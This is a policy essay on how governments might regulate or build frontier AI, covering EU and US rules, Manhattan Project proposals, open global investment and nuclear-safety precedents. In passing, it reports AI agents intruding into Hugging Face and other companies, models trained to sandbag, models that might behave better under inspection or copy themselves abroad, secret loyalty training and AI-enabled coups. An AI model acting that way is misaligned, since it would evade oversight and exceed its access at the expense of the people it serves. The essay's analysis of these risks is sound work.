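Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Congress is still debating a similar power. Developers do not need approval before release, but under the Act those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm and report serious incidents.

The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test a model, either itself or through independent experts. If the tests raise a serious and well-supported concern about large-scale harm, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. Where necessary, it can also restrict a model's sale or have the developer withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in revenue could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Developers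 can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts.

These powers resemble emergency orders more than licensing, because a developer can sell a model until the Commission acts. The Commission can use them to keep a foreign developer's model out of Europe, but they generally do not cover a model that an American or Chinese company uses only in its own laboratories.

### Capture and political abuse

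Economists have long warned that an industry can capture its regulator and obtain rules that suit established firms. Kahn reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of trying to do this through "fear-mongering". There is some evidence for the warning in drug approval. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Lacy Glenn Thomas found that FDA rules greatly reduced the research productivity of small American drug companies. The largest companies suffered much less and gained sales because they had fewer competitors.

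Congress can reduce this danger by exempting small firms. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a private tester. A start-up that trained a frontier model would mainly have to publish a report on the model's risks and disclose serious incidents. Licensing is harder on start-ups, because a company with one product earns nothing from that product while waiting for a license. But an exemption based on size would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

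Established firms can also use their influence to keep rules weak. Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests shaped its draft more than its safety concerns did. A high standard of proof would protect developers from mistaken blocks, but it would also make dangerous models harder to block.

Political abuse is probably the more urgent worry after June. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a new model, or that blocks a company while approving a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It does not claim that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to discover either one under an unpublished framework.

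The best reply is that the government blocked a model in June without any new law. If Congress passes no law, officials will keep a power that has no published criteria and little court review. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would have to give written reasons for each order and send it to Congress, and orders would expire. The Act would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, although an administration might try to avoid its limits by citing some other danger.

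These protections would not keep politics out of the decisions. The Secretary of Commerce serves the president and would appoint the official who licenses the private testers. An unjustified order could also do a company lasting damage within 45 days, because the leading companies are often only a few months apart. The power to approve models is even easier to abuse, because an official can hurt a company just by not answering. A licensing law would at least need to set deadlines and require officials to give reasons.

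Requiring a judge's consent before the government can block a model, as Anthropic proposes, protects companies best. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so the process need not be slow. But the government would have to prove a near-term danger before it could act, even if the testers were unsure.

### Slowness and foreign rivals

An approval system works only as fast as its reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a required test before release is effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. If five developers each submitted a model every two months, officials would have to review 30 models a year. A team that spent 30 days on each could review about 12, so the agency would need three teams. With only one team, it would either delay most of the models or, under a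 law like Gottheimer's, allow many to be released before their reviews were finished.

More money can speed up reviews. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines, and over the following decade typical review times fell from about two years to about one. But Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in a 2008 study that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to turn out to have serious safety problems. Officials rushing to meet deadlines seem to have resolved some doubts in the companies' favour.

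AI has far fewer developers than the drug industry, so officials could work with each of them continuously. The SAFE AI Act proposes placing evaluators inside companies, where they could start testing during training instead of waiting for a finished model. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are about five leading laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

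Laws also take time to pass and come into force. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. At the rate the British testers estimated in February, models could by then complete hacking tasks about 14 times as long as those they could complete when the act became law. The Secretary's emergency powers would cover part of this gap because they would start almost immediately.

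The last objection is that blocking a model gives foreign competitors time to catch up. The Associated Press reports that Trump resists anything that could hinder an industry he considers critical to global competition. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

The strength of this objection depends on what officials block. If they delay only the release, the company loses sales but can keep developing the model and maintain its technical lead. Withholding a dangerous model may even protect that lead, because foreign competitors cannot buy access to it or study its answers. A limit on how fast models improve, as in the SAFE AI Act, is much riskier if a competitor abroad keeps going. The United States could more easily justify a long limit if other countries accepted the same one.

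The June directive also shows that a badly designed block can weaken the country that imposes it. It locked out potential enemies, but also allies and Anthropic's own foreign researchers. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, warned that the directive might persuade Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China.

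## State-controlled development

The bills in Congress would let officials stop a private company's model. Some people want governments to go further and take charge of building the most capable models. They often call for a "Manhattan Project", after the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, but they don't all mean the same thing by the term.

### Plans that share a name

Samuel Hammond, an economist, wanted the government to pay for safety work that companies leave undone. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), he noted that companies were not eager to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that are easier to understand but work less well. Such models would be useful to researchers. When OpenAI tried to explain the 307,200 neurons (small calculating units) in GPT-2, it found good explanations for only about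 1,000. Hammond wanted public data centres where outside scientists could study large models, and he wanted to compel the leading companies to work together on safety.

Hammond's plan would also require companies to train the riskiest models in government data centres with no connection to outside networks. The government would pay to train models too powerful for any company to train profitably, including some that might be dangerous, so that people could see years ahead what was coming. Hammond accepted that one of these might be a superintelligence. On Yudkowsky's reasoning, training it could be the first critical try, even in a government building.

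Hammond estimated that GPT-4 cost no more than $200 million to train and that the original Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money, enough to train 120 such models. According to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. At that price, $24 billion would pay for about a fortieth of one run. A programme of that size could still do a great deal of safety research on smaller models, but it could not stay ahead of the industry.

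In "The Project", chapter IV of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also called such a project the only sane option. He expected the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily into a single national project and work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. In December 2026, the leading companies are still separate and private, although the government has much more influence over their releases than it had in 2024.

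The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar project the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All 12 commissioners approved the report, which calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would pay AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts, and suppliers would have to give their orders top priority. Neither measure concerns safety. The public cannot see everything the commission now advises, because its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) places one recommendation on technology competition with China in a classified annex.

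Supporters of an international project usually compare it with CERN, the European physics laboratory, or Intelsat, a group of countries that built a satellite network. Forethought suggests nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would also need two thirds of the founders to agree, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight.

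This plan includes several precautions against an American takeover of the project. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each of these countries would also hold only part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

### The case for a single project

A single national project would have no domestic rival to beat. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams with fewer rivals usually take more care. One project could also pause without first persuading domestic competitors to do the same.

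Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow once AI systems began to improve AI. He imagines officials who have ambiguous evidence about the next model's aims and are considering a three-month delay when they learn that China has stolen the current model. He would rather have a government decide whether to delay than several start-ups under commercial pressure, although he isn't confident that a government would decide well.

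Pooling the companies' chips might also give the United States a longer lead over China. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains that going faster at first could then make the project safer, because the lead would let it go slowly later, when the systems became dangerous.

Aschenbrenner also argues for state control on democratic grounds. He expects superintelligence to be the most powerful military weapon in the world, at least at first, and he doesn't want a company's chief executive to command it. Courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for a long time. He writes that the arrangements AI companies made to restrain themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably meant OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

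Aschenbrenner is especially worried about theft. A developer's precautions protect nobody if a hostile state can copy the weights and run the model without those precautions, and he doubts that any private company could keep out Chinese intelligence. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance of losing a model to thieves in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 41%, about four times the risk for a single project with the same defences. But if the government helped each company cut its risk to 2%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to just under 10%, about the same as for the single project.

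Forethought thinks the government could help companies or require them to meet a high standard. A single project would also be a more tempting target, so it might face earlier and more serious attacks.

One project could stop more easily than five companies, but its leaders may not want to stop. Forethought points out that a government that centralised AI to beat China would find a pause politically harder. Many physicists joined the original Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. When Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he left, but most of his colleagues carried on, and the United States tested the bomb about two months after Germany surrendered.

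### What a single project would lose

Competing developers try different methods and have the skill and motive to expose one another's faults. Within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions by their own models. A single project would have no competitor whose disclosures pressured it to make its own, and much of its work would be secret. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems widely, because no rival could take its customers.

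Forethought worries most about concentration of power. With one project, fewer independent experts could discover that someone had secretly trained the models to be loyal to a small group. The government could promise to sell access and accept outside checks, but it could break those promises without losing business to a competitor. Officials might abuse a power to approve private models, but they would have far more power to abuse if they controlled the only advanced model.

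In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) notes that the Manhattan Project had little oversight. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it after President Roosevelt died. To avoid repeating this, Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

A deeper problem with Aschenbrenner's trust in existing institutions is that they restrain a government partly by making it depend on people who can refuse to obey, and AI could replace those people. He himself warns that the head of an AI company might stage a coup without employees' help, since AI would already have replaced most of them. A president could do the same once AI systems had replaced enough soldiers, police and intelligence analysts.

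Forethought's best guess is that a national project would also intensify the race between states. China could respond by combining its own companies, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The American project might also lose time to bureaucracy, so its lead might not grow.

Forethought concluded in 2024, with great uncertainty, that centralising would probably do more harm than good. It put the risk from AI systems with the wrong aims below 10%, and a higher estimate could reverse the conclusion. Suppose a single project would reduce the chance of an AI takeover by a quarter but add a 3% chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of a takeover starts at 8%, the project removes 2 percentage points of risk and adds 3. If it starts at 40%, the project removes 10 points and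 still adds 3, which makes it well worthwhile.

In a 2026 note, Forethought is more favourable to an international project, tentatively calling it the best feasible plan. Democratic governments that feared one another's power would probably insist on checks. But Forethought admits that such a project might be more bureaucratic and harder to secure than a national one, and might concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

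### Private companies with owners everywhere

Bostrom proposes open global investment as an alternative to public ownership. Private companies would build AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government could still block a product or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies. Bostrom thinks countries would have less reason to race against or sabotage a project they partly owned.

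He also argues that shares would spread the benefits more evenly than nationalisation. Americans make up only 4.2% of the world's population, so a project that belonged equally to all of them would leave out the other 95.8%. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone owns the same amount and 1 that one person owns everything, he scores such a project at 0.96 and estimates the world's existing share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and share ownership would still give the poorest people almost nothing, though he adds that governments could tax the profits and buy shares for their citizens.

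The plan does not specify how many developers there should be. Bostrom considers one version with several companies and another in which the government licenses only one. Under the second version, a country could end the race between its own companies without owning the one it licenses.

Dean Ball responded that Bostrom had reinvented capitalism with the rule of law and light regulation. In *AI #132 Part 2*, thezvi quotes this and adds that nobody should trust a government not to seize the companies as AGI approaches, given how the American government had recently treated the chipmaker Intel. The export controls of June 2026, which shut every foreigner out of Anthropic's newest models, give foreign investors another reason for distrust.

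Bostrom's remedies for this problem include placing data centres abroad, where the American government could not easily seize them. This would also make them harder to inspect or shut down in an emergency, so a measure that reassured investors might weaken the safety controls his plan depends on.

*open global investment comparisons and critique* reports another objection, from Wei Dai, that the plan would reward company leaders and early investors for increasing the risk to humanity. Bostrom replied that it might be a mistake to punish people afterwards for following existing incentives, but that his plan could allow for higher taxes. He is not strongly convinced of the proposal and offers it mainly for comparison with others.

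### How careful states were with nuclear technology

People who want the state to build AI often point to nuclear weapons, which no government leaves to private companies. States have kept them for eight decades without an accidental nuclear explosion, though some accidents have come close. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a government engineer later wrote that a single switch had prevented one from exploding.

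The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test is evidence against the idea that states are especially careful. Shortly before the test, forecasters reported that the winds had become less favourable, but the commanders went ahead. The bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force, and the people of Rongelap, an island in the path of the fallout, were not evacuated until two days later. The US Atomic Energy Commission then announced that the islanders had no burns and were all well, although many had already felt sick, and burns and hair loss soon appeared. The commission's chairman also wrongly suggested that a Japanese fishing boat caught in the fallout had been inside the danger zone.

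Governments did eventually respond to the fallout from such tests. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. No company could have made that agreement, but the governments took nine years after Bravo to reach it.

The Atomic Energy Commission built US nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it also had to promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. In the mid-1960s its experts estimated that the worst reactor accident might kill 45,000 people, but the commission did not publish the estimate until 1973. At public hearings in 1972, some of its specialists said they doubted that reactors' emergency cooling systems would work as claimed. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

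In the Soviet Union, the state designed, built, ran and inspected the reactors. Tests at a Lithuanian plant in 1983 showed that lowering the control rods of a Chernobyl-type reactor, which should shut it down, could briefly raise its power. The designers told other plants about the problem but did not correct it in time. This fault probably helped cause the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986. The authorities took about 36 hours to begin evacuating the nearest town, and told the public only after a Swedish plant had detected the radiation. Soviet officials at first blamed mainly the operators. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers did not give the reactor's design much more of the blame until 1992.

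These cases do not show that private owners are more careful. The company that ran the Fukushima reactors calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres, far above its defences, but it had still not raised them when the tsunami struck in 2011. Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as in the United States before 1974. In all three countries, the people who checked reactors answered to an organisation that wanted more reactors built.

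The US Navy is an exception. Under Admiral Hyman Rickover, one programme designed its reactors, trained the crews and enforced the safety rules, and the navy reports no reactor accident that harmed people or the environment. The Soviet navy had several fatal reactor accidents. A state builder that checks itself can evidently be very careful, but government ownership does not guarantee that it will be.

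### What differs with AI

In 1942 there was no atomic weapons industry, so the American government could start from the beginning and control the scarce materials. Today private companies employ most of the leading AI researchers and already have the models. A government would have to buy, merge or command these companies, and some of their staff might leave. Forethought acknowledges that talented people might be reluctant to join a government project.

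The nuclear cases also involved machines that engineers understood fairly well. The bomb's designers could calculate whether it would ignite the atmosphere, but nobody can yet calculate how a powerful model will behave. Unlike a reactor, a model might recognise an inspection and behave better during it, or copy itself to another country if it malfunctions.

After the Chernobyl disaster, people used what they had learned to modify the other reactors of the same type. A state that built a dangerous superintelligence might not survive to correct its mistake.

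### Building and testing are separate jobs

A government can test models without building any, as the British and American institutes do. It can also build a model and let nobody else test it. On the single-planet argument, someone must find a fatal fault before the critical try and then hold the system back. A government can do this directly by testing systems, if it has the power to act on the results. Building the system in its own laboratory would not achieve this, because the government would face the same critical try and would also have a project of its own to defend.

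Building models sometimes helps with testing, as when AISI trained models to sandbag for its detection experiment. Hammond's public data centres could support much more of this work, which doesn't require the government to own the country's most capable model.

A central body could also have the power to stop everyone without state ownership. Forethought suggests that several projects could continue if each needed the body's approval before training a much more capable model. This would keep some competition between methods, but its success would depend on the body's judgement and on whether foreign developers accepted similar limits.

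David Krueger, who helped found AISI and left in early 2024, doubts that testing is good enough for this role. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he tells Mattila in an interview that safety tests provide "false assurances". He wants governments to get rid of the largest AI data centres and the means of making advanced AI chips. He is also wary of the state monitoring what everyone does on their computers, because this would concentrate power and probably fail. Mattila objects that strict controls on AI could restrict free speech and favour companies with political connections. If Krueger is right about the tests, governments have a reason to forbid more, but not to build the systems themselves, since their own models would be just as hard to test.

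The best remaining case for a state project is that private companies might prove impossible to secure or regulate. If a government built a frontier model, it would still need testers who had the authority to stop the project and whose budget and careers did not depend on it. Congress took 20 years to make that separation for nuclear reactors. Keeping testers independent would be harder in a secret AI project, because few outsiders could tell whether they were doing their job.
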